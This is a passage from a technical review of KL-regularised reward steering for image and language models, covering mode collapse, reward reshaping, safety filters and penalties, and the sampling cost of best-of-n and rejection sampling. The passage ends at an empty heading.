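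GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself often lacks variety, so a perfect optimiser would collapse too. Their argument starts from the relative odds of two outputs, in which Z cancels:

log [p_β(a)/p_β(b)] = log [p_base(a)/p_base(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

The target's log-odds of one output over another are the base model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. This is why a small β turned a modest score gap into a near-certainty for the two portraits described earlier. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a common setting in language-model training. That gap multiplies the odds by e^100, or more than 10^43. In a Bradley–Terry model, the same gap means that about 52.5 percent of people prefer the higher-reward output.

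When the rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and β has no effect. Suppose a base model prompted with "a bird" draws 15 robins for every heron, and every picture gets the same score. The exact target then has the same ratio of robins to herons at every value of β. Lowering β makes herons more common only if the reward favours them.

If the output that is rarer under the base model has the higher reward, β determines which of the two is more likely after reweighting. They are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in base log-probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a base probability of about 1.7 percent, and a better one had a reward of 1 and a base probability of about 0.26 percent. By the formula, these two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. The first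 output was more likely under the trained model at β = 0.15, and the second was more likely at β = 0.10.

Reversing the order of the distributions in the penalty, to KL(p_base ‖ q), can make the target less varied, even though it is a common proposal for keeping variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target becomes proportional to p_base(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their base proportions. For the four images at β = 1, Λ is about 3.09 and image 4 gets 56 percent of the probability, compared with 29 percent under the usual penalty.

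Reweighting does not always reduce variety. In the temperature table, the chance of a match falls from 0.37 in the base model to 0.27 at β = 1, because the reward favours images that the base model rarely makes. The chance rises again only when β is small. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measure to compare the variety of a trained model's responses with that of human responses. It splits the gap into a part caused by imperfect training, which may shrink with more data, and a part caused by the objective, which remains even if training is perfect. The paper leaves open whether the exact target is usually less varied than human responses, since this depends on the reward, the base model and the human responses.

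Real image generators also have far more possible outputs than these small examples. The odds between two kinds of picture in the target depend on how often the base model produces each kind and on the average of exp(r/β) within it. At a low temperature, the target can still contain many different pictures if their rewards are nearly equal. But if the reward model scores the best pictures in one style slightly above the best in other styles, that style may take most of the probability.

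### How much of the observed collapse the target explains

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer with 1 or 2 at random. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates samples and an algorithm makes the high-reward ones more likely. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one answer, which in most of them was 1, the more likely answer under the base model.

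The equal rewards explain why 2 did not become more common, but not why it disappeared. The exact target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so both numbers should have survived unless the base model almost never answered 2. Any run that settled on 2 moved away from the target altogether. Training itself probably caused part of the collapse. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute it to training, specifically to the tendency of reverse KL to favour some high-probability regions of the target over others. GX-Chen and colleagues respond to this kind of explanation by arguing that a sufficiently flexible model can match a target with many peaks with either forward or reverse KL. The disagreement is partly about how flexible a large network is in practice.

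Raising β strengthens the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model, including its weaknesses, so it helps most when the base model is already varied. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters at six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, on tasks with checkable answers. On PantryPlan, the variety score was 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training at β = 0.3, and the trained model solved 82.5 percent of problems at least once in eight attempts. On MathIR, the same β gave a variety score of only 0.10, and the model solved 20.7 percent of problems. A rival method that rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training solved 81.6 percent of the MathIR problems, but its variety score was even lower, at 0.04.

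### A target with several peaks

Since the reward determines the target, GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold above which any output counts as good. It then picks an anchor z, the good output that the base model is most likely to produce, and gives every good output x the adjusted reward

r(z) + β [log p_base(z) − log p_base(x)].

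A good output that is rare under the base model gets a reward bonus that exactly cancels its rarity. All good outputs then have the same probability under the new target distribution. Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards.

With a threshold of 2, images 3 and 4 both count as good, and image 3 is the anchor. At β = 0.1, the ordinary target almost always produces image 4, while the new target produces images 3 and 4 about half the time each. The mean of the original reward falls from 3.0 to 2.5 because the method ignores differences in reward above the threshold. The method suits cases where those differences are small or unreliable.

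In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often while keeping the correct format. The results on open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model, then counted how many of ten answers to the same prompt were meaningfully different.

| Training method | Different answers out of ten | Difference in meaning | Score from a second reward model |
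|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| Ordinary training (RLOO) | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

Ordinary training did not measurably reduce the number of different answers, which has a standard error of about 0.25. Only MARA with the reversed penalty made a clear difference to that number. The measure of difference in meaning fell under ordinary training, and MARA did not restore it. A third experiment used MARA to search for drug-like molecules with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations. At the lower of two quality thresholds, MARA found about 4 percent more good molecules than the standard method on each of two tasks, and the molecules were about as varied in structure.

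Applying the method to image generators would raise two problems. The method needs the base model's probability for each sample, which a language model computes while generating text but a diffusion sampler does not. It also makes all outputs that score above the threshold equally likely, regardless of their probability under the base model. If a reward model wrongly scores a bizarre image above the threshold, the new target makes that image as likely as any good, ordinary one, even if the base model would almost never produce it.

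## Safety scores as filters and penalties

A reward for attractive images does not keep unsafe ones rare, so developers usually add a second score that measures safety. They can use it to reject finished samples, to subtract a penalty from the reward, or to limit the share of unsafe samples, with an algorithm computing the penalty needed to meet that limit. With a perfect safety score and an exact sampler, these methods produce closely related distributions. They behave differently when the safety score is sometimes wrong or the aesthetic reward tends to be higher for unsafe images.

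### How models learn to score safety

Most image safety classifiers are trained to predict labels from people who have marked images as safe or unsafe under a written list of harm categories. *CompAgent* (2025) uses categories from the UnsafeBench dataset, such as hate, harassment and self-harm, and its classifier returns a category as well as a safe or unsafe rating. Many newer classifiers are vision-language models that take the written policy as input, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. *FVH-Bench* (2026) gives the same ten-part policy to four models, including the specialised classifier ShieldGemma 2 and the general-purpose GPT-5.4. *SafeVision* (2025) can also give a short reason for its decision.

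Many classifiers also output a probability or a graded score, which a steering method can use directly. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) scores each image as 1 minus the output of Q16, a common classifier of inappropriate images, plus a weighted score for how well the image matches the prompt. The developer can instead turn a classifier's score into a yes/no decision by picking a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unsafe images but also blocks more safe ones.

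For text, Safe RLHF (2023) trains a separate cost model on people's judgments of which of two responses is more harmful. The model fits these judgments with the Bradley–Terry formula, which determines only the differences between costs, so it also trains on safe/unsafe labels to make positive costs mean "unsafe". *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five responses to a prompt supply five labels but ten comparisons, and even if all five are safe, the comparisons push up the cost of the least safe one.

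In one example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told to call a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model rated this response unsafe. Their own model, trained on labels alone, rated it safe, and it agreed with human safety judgments about 92 percent of the time. However, their labels are strict, and any information that could help someone do harm counts as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

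### What a filter leaves behind

A filter runs a safety classifier on each finished sample and discards those it labels unsafe. If the classifier is perfect, only safe samples remain, and their probabilities relative to one another are the same as in the original model.

Suppose that 5 percent of a base model's images are unsafe, and that a filter misses 10 percent of the unsafe images and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 images, 50 are unsafe, and 5 of those pass the filter along with 931 of the 950 safe ones. The unsafe share falls to 5/936, or about 0.53 percent. The filter multiplies the odds of an unsafe image by 0.10/0.98, or roughly a tenth, so the unsafe share after filtering depends on the share before it. If a prompt produces unsafe images half the time, about 9 percent of the images that pass the same filter would be unsafe.

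A filter that wrongly blocks only 2 percent of safe images may still remove nearly all medical drawings or classical nudes if most of those images are of these kinds.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter leaves the generator unchanged. Filtering therefore offers little protection when people can download the model and run it without the filter.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

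A penalty lowers the reward of every unsafe image by a fixed amount c. In the reweighted distribution, this multiplies the odds of an unsafe image by exp(−c/β). Reducing the share of unsafe images from 5 percent to 0.1 percent means lowering the odds from 1/19 to 1/999, a factor of about 52.6. c/β must therefore equal ln(52.6), or about 3.96, so c is about 3.96 at β = 1 and about 0.4 at β = 0.1.

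This calculation assumes a perfect classifier. With the error rates in the filter example, the same penalty would leave about 0.62 percent of images unsafe, because it doesn't apply to unsafe images that the classifier misses. A larger penalty brings the share closer to the filter's 0.53 percent but never below it.

A high aesthetic reward can outweigh a penalty. Suppose the average of exp(r/β) is e times as high among unsafe images as among safe ones. The aesthetic reward alone would then raise the unsafe share from 5 percent to about 12.5 percent, and reducing it to 0.1 percent would require a c/β of 4.96. A perfect filter would still block every unsafe image, whatever its aesthetic reward. The imperfect filter would leave an unsafe share of about 1.4 percent if its error rates stayed the same on the steered images.

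If every unsafe image scores g points above comparable safe ones before the penalty c is subtracted, reweighting multiplies the odds of an unsafe image by exp((g − c)/β). Lowering β therefore makes unsafe images rarer if c is larger than g, and more common if c is smaller.

### Evidence that aesthetic rewards favour unsafe images

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested whether reward models sexualise people when the prompt does not ask for it. They used ReNO, which optimises the starting noise and which Mannering and colleagues later used to study attractiveness. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a woman holding a phone. A separate classifier rated each image before and after optimisation. They counted any image not rated neutral as NSFW (not safe for work), so the counts include mildly suggestive images.

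Optimising for PickScore raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 points for images of men. The share of visible skin rose too, again by more than twice as much for women. PickScore had the largest effect of the reward models tested, but on one generator ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor showed a similar gap between women and men. ImageReward showed this gap even though its annotators were told to consider harmlessness.

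Like the attractiveness study, the ReNO results show which direction the rewards push, but not the ratio of average weights in the illustration above.

*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) offers weaker evidence about the aesthetic predictor. Images from prompts that tend to produce explicit content scored at least 0.64 points higher than images from safe prompts. The two sets of prompts may also differ in style or subject, but if explicit content caused the whole difference, steering at β = 0.64 would multiply the odds of an explicit image by about e, as in the illustration.

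Base models also contribute to the problem. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people gave higher NSFW ratings to images from negatively worded beauty prompts than to images of women from neutral prompts, so asking for beauty is not the only cause of sexualised images. One of the generators was trained only on images marked safe for work, yet it still produced some nudity. Because the share of unsafe images before any penalty varies with the wording of the prompt, the same penalty can leave very different unsafe rates on different prompts.

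For language models, some developers remove the preference for unsafe outputs from the training data. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a method that finds pairs in which people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one and swaps the two, so that the safe response is always marked as preferred.

### Measured effects on an image generator

Kumar and colleagues built safety into the reward they used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4. They averaged HPSv2's text vectors for safe descriptions and for unsafe ones, then found the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one. When a prompt looked unsafe, they shifted its vector in that direction before comparing it with the image. The reward was then high for images that matched a safer version of the prompt.

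The table compares this reward with several alternatives on prompts that ask for nudity. It shows the average unsafe score from NudeNet, a nudity detector, and FID, which measures how far the generated images are from a reference set. Lower is better for both. The last column is a CLIP score, which measures how well the images match the prompt, and higher is better.

| Reward used in training | Unsafe score | FID | Match with prompt |
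|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.99 | 90.9 | 27.1 |
| CLIP-based safety reward | 0.246 | 99.6 | 28.8 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty such as −5 for flagged images | 0.151 | 103.4 | 28.4 |
| Negative of the CLIP score, trained on unsafe prompts only | 0.018 | 167.5 | 23.3 |
| Shifted-prompt reward | 0.002 | 98.5 | 28.7 |

The fixed penalty helped less than one would expect from its size. One likely reason is that the training algorithm compares each image only with others made for the same prompt. If the classifier flags all of them, the penalty cancels out and the model learns nothing from it.

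On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts designed to elicit inappropriate images, Q16 flagged 48.9 percent of the base model's images and 18.1 percent of those from the main fine-tuned version. NudeNet's count of nude body parts fell from 646 to 31. Another version, trained with unsafe descriptions only, lowered the count to 15, but Q16 flagged 33.4 percent of its images. The paper's abstract reports the best figure from each version, although no single model achieved both.

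Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, rose from 42.1 to 47.8 percent. Part of the gain probably came from training on thousands of similar prompts, since a version trained only on nudity prompts reached 44.1 percent. But image quality on ordinary prompts, measured by FID, worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. A variant that used a wider range of safety descriptions scored only 10.8 percent on GenEval.

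A single quality measure can miss such losses. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested eight safety methods on the same base model. One of them, AdvUnlearn, had just 23 nudity detections in Kumar and colleagues' comparison. Its CLIP score fell only from 0.31 to 0.29, but its scores fell from 0.37 to 0.19 for giving objects the right colours and from 0.45 to 0.21 for showing the right number of objects. Large losses are not inevitable, since another method, VISU, kept most of these scores close to the base model's.

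### Setting a limit and finding the penalty

With a constraint, the developer chooses an acceptable level of harm and an algorithm finds the penalty that meets it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do this for language models. They maximise the average reward minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. The solution is again a reweighted distribution, with the reward r(x) replaced by

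r(x) − λ · cost(x),

where λ acts as a price for harm. Raising λ never raises the average cost under this distribution, so a simple binary search can find the right value. The method samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and uses their weights to estimate the average cost at different values of λ.

If the cost is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one, the average cost is the unsafe rate. In the earlier illustration, a limit of 0.1 percent would give λ/β = 3.96, or 4.96 if the aesthetic reward favoured unsafe images by a factor of e. The constraint gives the same distribution as a well-chosen penalty, but the developer doesn't have to know in advance how strongly the reward favours unsafe outputs. The calibration prompts must still resemble those users will send.

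Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on two language models with about 3 billion parameters, using best-of-n selection. For one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. With smaller values, the average learned cost score exceeded the limit, and larger values made the responses less helpful than necessary. Because the limit applied to an average, these results don't show what share of responses was unsafe. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses instead, its ratings barely changed with λ. The researchers argue that it mixes up helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. That is plausible, but the clearest evidence of improvement still comes from learned scores.

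A limit on an average can also allow failures to be concentrated in a few prompts. For example, a limit of 1 percent on the unsafe rate across all prompts would allow one prompt in a hundred to produce unsafe outputs every time. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) distinguishes average constraints from pointwise constraints, which every sample must satisfy. Training also does not always meet the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF, which adjusts λ during training, gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will satisfy its constraint.

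Pandit and colleagues instead fix λ and apply the penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Exceeding the limit by ε incurs a penalty of λε and can raise the reward by at most R, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Setting λ to R/ε therefore keeps the excess within ε, if training finds the best solution. The guarantee covers only the average, so individual outputs can still be unsafe.

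### The filtered model and the pass rate

A safety filter gives a yes/no answer, and Dymetman works out what follows when that answer is the whole reward: 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. Let A be the share of the base model's outputs that pass. The filtered model is

p\*(x) = p_base(x)/A if x passes, and 0 otherwise.

Many distributions produce only accepted outputs, including one that repeats a single output forever. For any such distribution q,

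KL(q ‖ p_base) = KL(q ‖ p\*) + log(1/A).

Among models that produce only outputs that pass the filter, the filtered model is the closest to the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/A), where A is the fraction of the base model's outputs that pass. That is about 0.05 nats if 95 percent pass and 2.3 nats if only 10 percent do.

At a temperature above zero, the reweighted distribution still produces some rejected outputs. Its pass rate μ is

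μ = A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β)),

and solving for the temperature gives

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A).

Setting the base model's pass rate A to 0.95 and the target pass rate μ to 0.999 gives 1/β = 3.96, the same as before, because a reward of 1 for passing shifts the odds as much as a penalty of 1 for failing. The right β depends heavily on the base model. A 90 percent pass rate requires β = 0.23 if 10 percent of the base model's outputs pass and β = 0.45 if half do. If 90 percent already pass, no steering is needed. Dymetman therefore suggests estimating A from a batch of samples, choosing a target pass rate, and calculating β from the two.

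As β falls, μ approaches 1 and the reweighted distribution approaches the filtered model. The total variation distance between them, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other, is 1 − μ. The forward KL divergence, KL(p\* ‖ p_β), is −log μ, so it also shrinks to zero. But the reverse KL divergence, KL(p_β ‖ p\*), is infinite at every positive β, because p_β gives some probability to outputs that the filtered model never produces.

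The filtered model therefore cannot serve as a target for training with reverse KL. A standard language model gives every possible text some probability, including texts the filter rejects, so its reverse KL from the filtered model is infinite. This is true whether it produces rejected text half the time or once in a billion attempts, so a training algorithm cannot use reverse KL to determine which of two such models is better.

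### Why a limited model collapses onto a few accepted outputs

Training can instead aim at p_β with a small β. This would work well if the network could represent p_β, but Dymetman argues that it usually can't. The objective J, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, then has to choose among imperfect models. For two models q and q′ with pass rates μ and μ′, the difference is

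J(q′) − J(q) = (μ′ − μ) − β · [KL(q′ ‖ p_base) − KL(q ‖ p_base)].

When β is small, even a slight advantage in pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety. In an example with five possible outputs, one model passes 93 percent of the time, and its total variation distance from the filtered model is only 0.07. A second model passes 98 percent of the time but gives 88 percent of its probability to a single output, and its distance from the filtered model is 0.54. The second model scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.064.

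A language model can reach a high pass rate by memorising one accepted text. Matching the filtered model is much harder, because each token choice must reflect how many of its possible continuations will pass.

Dymetman demonstrates this with texts of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A text passes if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible texts pass, and the base model passes about 35 percent of the time. In the trained model, the third symbol can depend only on the second, so the model cannot in general match it to the first. The model can still always pass by repeating the same symbol three times. Dymetman calculates the result exactly over all 27 texts, so it has no sampling noise.

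| β | What the trained model produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, with the rest spread over about 19 texts |
| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20% and 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.05 | 000 in 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% |

The filtered model gives about 49 percent of its probability to the six accepted texts that don't repeat a single symbol, and the trained model almost never produces them at low temperatures. The trained model's total variation distance from the filtered model settles near 0.67, although a model of the same limited kind can get as close as 0.37. The pattern held for eight randomly chosen base models.

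Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction for real language models, not a theorem. Collapse can also happen when capacity is not limited. When Dymetman let the third symbol depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent the filtered model exactly, but training at a small β still collapsed. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

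### Training towards the filtered model with other divergences

Forward KL, KL(p\* ‖ q), avoids the infinity because it averages only over outputs that the filtered model produces. It heavily penalises a model for omitting any of them, which preserves variety. In the three-symbol experiment, the best model by this measure passes the filter only about 39 percent of the time, barely more than the base model, so forward KL would be nearly useless on its own as a safety measure.

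Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences with a setting α that moves from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. During training, each output x receives a score of

(p\*(x)/q(x))^(1−α) − 1,

with a cap to keep training stable. Rejected outputs always score −1. At a low α, accepted outputs score higher if the current model produces them too rarely. As α approaches 1, all accepted outputs score nearly the same, and training becomes ordinary reward maximisation, which has no reason to preserve variety.

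The method was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With α at 0.25, the model solved more of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts than any rival method did. With α at 0.995 or above, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts but lost the ability to solve some hard problems.

A failed proof does little harm because the checker rejects it, whereas an unsafe image may reach a user. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to the filter could be more concerning when the aim is to control a model's behaviour. They point to related methods that may help but must run the checker again whenever the model is used.

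## Choosing among finished samples

Choosing among finished samples needs no access to the generator's weights or denoising steps. The selection rule determines the distribution of the chosen samples, and the most common rule, best-of-n, does not generally produce the reweighted distribution.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n samples independently and returns the one with the highest reward. If no two outputs tie, it returns x with probability

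F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n,

where F(x) is the chance that a single draw scores at or below r(x), and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores strictly below. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula. In the four-image example, best-of-4 returns image 3 when no draw is image 4 and at least one is image 3. The probability is 0.95⁴ − 0.80⁴, or about 0.405.

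| Distribution | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reweighted, β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.186 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Soft best-of-4, β = 1 | 0.251 | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.139 | 1.31 | 0.18 |
| Best-of-16 | under 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.412 | 0.560 | 2.53 | 1.70 |

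Best-of-4 has a slightly lower mean reward than the reweighted distribution at β = 1 and is slightly further from the base model. The same is true of best-of-16 relative to the reweighted distribution at β = 0.5, which has a mean reward of 2.55 at a KL divergence of 1.65 nats. No choice of n can give a higher mean reward than the reweighted distribution at the same KL divergence, but in this example the difference is small.

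Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it has no temperature to set, and multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which sample it picks. It also picks the highest-scoring image whether that image wins narrowly or by a wide margin.

Best-of-n matches a reweighted distribution when the reward is yes/no and ties are broken at random. Passing outputs keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the base model, and so do failing outputs. If a share A of the base model's outputs pass, best-of-n returns a passing output with probability 1 − (1 − A)^n. With A at 10 percent and 16 draws, that probability is about 81 percent.

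### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

The divergence of best-of-n from the base model has a simple limit:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The limit is 0.64 nats for 4 draws, 1.83 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the divergence, and they cite six papers, the earliest from 2020, that gave it as the exact value. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n returned the better one every time, the divergence would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing without bound as n increases.

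The formula log n − (n − 1)/n comes from ranking outputs by reward. If outputs never tie and each is very unlikely, a random draw's rank, measured from 0 to 1, is uniform. The highest of n ranks, u, then has density n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density gives the formula. It is nearly exact when the n draws rarely include the same output twice, so it should hold for image generators as long as the reward model gives different images different scores.

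Extra draws soon add little to the best reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that for normally distributed rewards, the expected highest reward among n draws grows only like √(2 log n) standard deviations. The average gain over a single draw is 1.03 standard deviations with 4 draws, 1.77 with 16 and 3.24 with 1,000.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws samples from the base model one at a time, accepts each with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and stops at the first acceptance. The probability of drawing x and accepting it is proportional to p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β), so the accepted sample follows the reweighted distribution exactly.

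In the four-image example, it takes about 5.9 draws on average to get an accepted image at β = 1 and about 13 at β = 0.5. With a yes/no filter, the method draws until a sample passes, which takes 1/A draws on average. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that this average equals exp(KL) for the filtered model.

The method needs a value for r_max, and a poor guess makes it slow or inaccurate. In the four-image example, setting r_max to 10 instead of 3 keeps the result exact but raises the average number of draws to about 6,400. Setting it to 2 makes image 4 appear only 13 percent of the time instead of 29, because an acceptance probability cannot exceed 1.

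Neural reward models seldom have a known maximum close to the scores they usually give. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) worked around this by drawing 64 candidates from a language model and using the highest reward among those not yet accepted as the maximum. This is practical, but exact only as the number of candidates grows without limit. They also point out that other language-model papers, including the one on Llama 2, use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n or keeping the top few samples. Those methods are the limit of true rejection sampling as β goes to zero.

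### Weighted resampling and soft best-of-n

Weighted resampling fixes the number of samples, n, in advance. It gives each sample x the weight exp(r(x)/β), then picks one with probability proportional to its weight. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) calls this soft best-of-n. The method needs neither r_max nor Z, because it divides the weights by their sum.

With n fixed, the method becomes best-of-n as β goes to zero and approaches sampling from the base model as β grows. With β fixed, it approaches sampling from the reweighted distribution as n grows. *Q-Probe* (2024) describes it as a constant-time approximation of rejection sampling.

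For finite n the result is not exact, and it usually leans towards the base model. With a single draw the weights have no effect at all, and with four draws at β = 1 the mean reward in the example is only 1.31. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* bounds the remaining error by

KL(p_β ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n),

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the four-image example CV² is 1.64, so the bound is 0.34 nats for 4 draws and 0.016 for 100. The actual error with 4 draws is about 0.10. More draws bring soft best-of-n closer to the reweighted distribution, whereas they carry ordinary best-of-n past it, until it returns image 4 every time.

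### Why exactness costs exponentially many draws

Suppose that rewards under the base model are normal with mean m and standard deviation s. The average weight is then exp(m/β + s²/(2β²)), and the average squared weight is exp(2m/β + 2s²/β²). The effective sample size of n draws is about n times the square of the first average divided by the second, which comes to

n · exp(−s²/β²).

At s/β = 1, the effective sample size is 37 percent of the number of samples drawn. It falls to 1.8 percent at s/β = 2 and 0.012 percent at s/β = 3. Ten thousand images would be equivalent to about 3,700, 180 and 1 equally weighted images, respectively.

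A more general result relates the number of samples needed to KL divergence. Importance sampling estimates averages under a target distribution by weighting samples from another distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that this takes roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the target's divergence from the sampling distribution. The threshold is sharp only if the logarithm of the density ratio stays close to its average. The same threshold applies when Z is unknown and the weights must be divided by their sum.

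For normal rewards, the KL divergence of the reweighted distribution is s²/(2β²), so exp(KL) is about 7 at s/β = 2 and 90 at s/β = 3. The effective-sample-size formula implies that each equally weighted sample takes more draws than that, 55 and 8,100 respectively. The formula uses the variance of the weights, which Chatterjee and Diaconis argue often overstates the number of draws needed. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives a version based on KL, by which each draw would count as 14 percent of an equally weighted sample at s/β = 2 and 1.1 percent at s/β = 3. The number of draws needed at s/β = 3 is hard to estimate precisely, because the logarithm of the density ratio varies by about 3 nats around an average of 4.5. Under both measures, halving β quadruples the exponent.

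The effective sample size calculated from the drawn weights can be high even when the draws miss the region where the target has most of its probability, because the weights of those draws may be nearly equal. For a similar reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the sample variance.

Estimating how often a steered model would produce something rare, such as an unsafe image, can take still more draws. The number then depends on the divergence of the target restricted to the rare outputs, a case that *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) analyses further. If the target is the same as the base model and one image in 1,000 is unsafe, this divergence gives about 1,000 draws, roughly the number needed to see one unsafe image.

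A better selection rule would not, in general, remove the need for many draws. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) considers every rule that returns one of n independent draws, and shows that a slightly modified form of rejection sampling is close to the best possible. About exp(KL/ε) draws are always enough to come within a total variation distance ε of the target, and some targets need nearly that many. Many targets need far fewer draws than this worst case, but without an upper limit on the density ratio, exact sampling can be impossible with any fixed number of draws.

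Best-of-n appears to need much less compute because it mostly misses the target's high-reward tail. At s/β = 3, the reweighted distribution has a mean reward 3 standard deviations above the base model's, and best-of-n reaches the same mean with about 450 draws. But 16 percent of samples from the reweighted distribution have rewards more than 4 standard deviations above the base model's mean, compared with only 1.4 percent of best-of-450 samples, because the base model produces such a sample about once in 32,000 draws.

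### Outputs that the base model almost never produces

Choosing one of n samples from the base model can make any kind of output at most n times as likely, because an output can be chosen only if it was drawn. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that finding a rare output depends on its base probability and the number of draws. If one in 100,000 of the base model's images is what the user wants, choosing among 16 draws with a perfect reward model returns such an image only about 0.016 percent of the time.

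*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured how much this matters for images by comparing a base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a version fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO to include the right objects, colours, counts and positions. Both models generated images for 398 new prompts, and an image counted as correct only if two automatic judges passed it.

| Method | Correct images |
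|---|---|
| One base image | 41.2% |
| Best-of-16, chosen by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best-of-16, chosen by a vision-language model | 58.8% |
| Best-of-16, chosen by the judges themselves | 75.6% |
| One fine-tuned image | 68.0% |

A correct image was often among the 16 samples, but the practical scorers failed to pick it. PickScore often prefers the more attractive image to the more faithful one, so it unsurprisingly helped little. When people judged the results, the vision-language model's choices scored 70.4 percent and fine-tuning scored 75.9 percent, a smaller gap than under the automatic judges. One of the automatic judges resembled the reward used in fine-tuning and missed more of the base model's correct images.

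The average combines very different results for two kinds of prompt. About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. For these, a person looking through eight base images found a correct one 52 percent of the time, while a single fine-tuned image was correct 92 percent of the time. For the other prompts, three base images were enough to match one fine-tuned image. One person judged the base images for each prompt in sequence, which may have favoured the base model, but the position gap appeared in all three of Bhatnagar's human checks.

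The fine-tuned model also solved 20 prompts that the base model missed in 128 attempts. The base model solved half of these when given 1,024 attempts. Most of the rest combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 1.75 seconds for one image from the fine-tuned model. Selection needs no training, and Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning reduce total GPU time only after about 134,000 prompts.

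### Best-of-n against other selection rules

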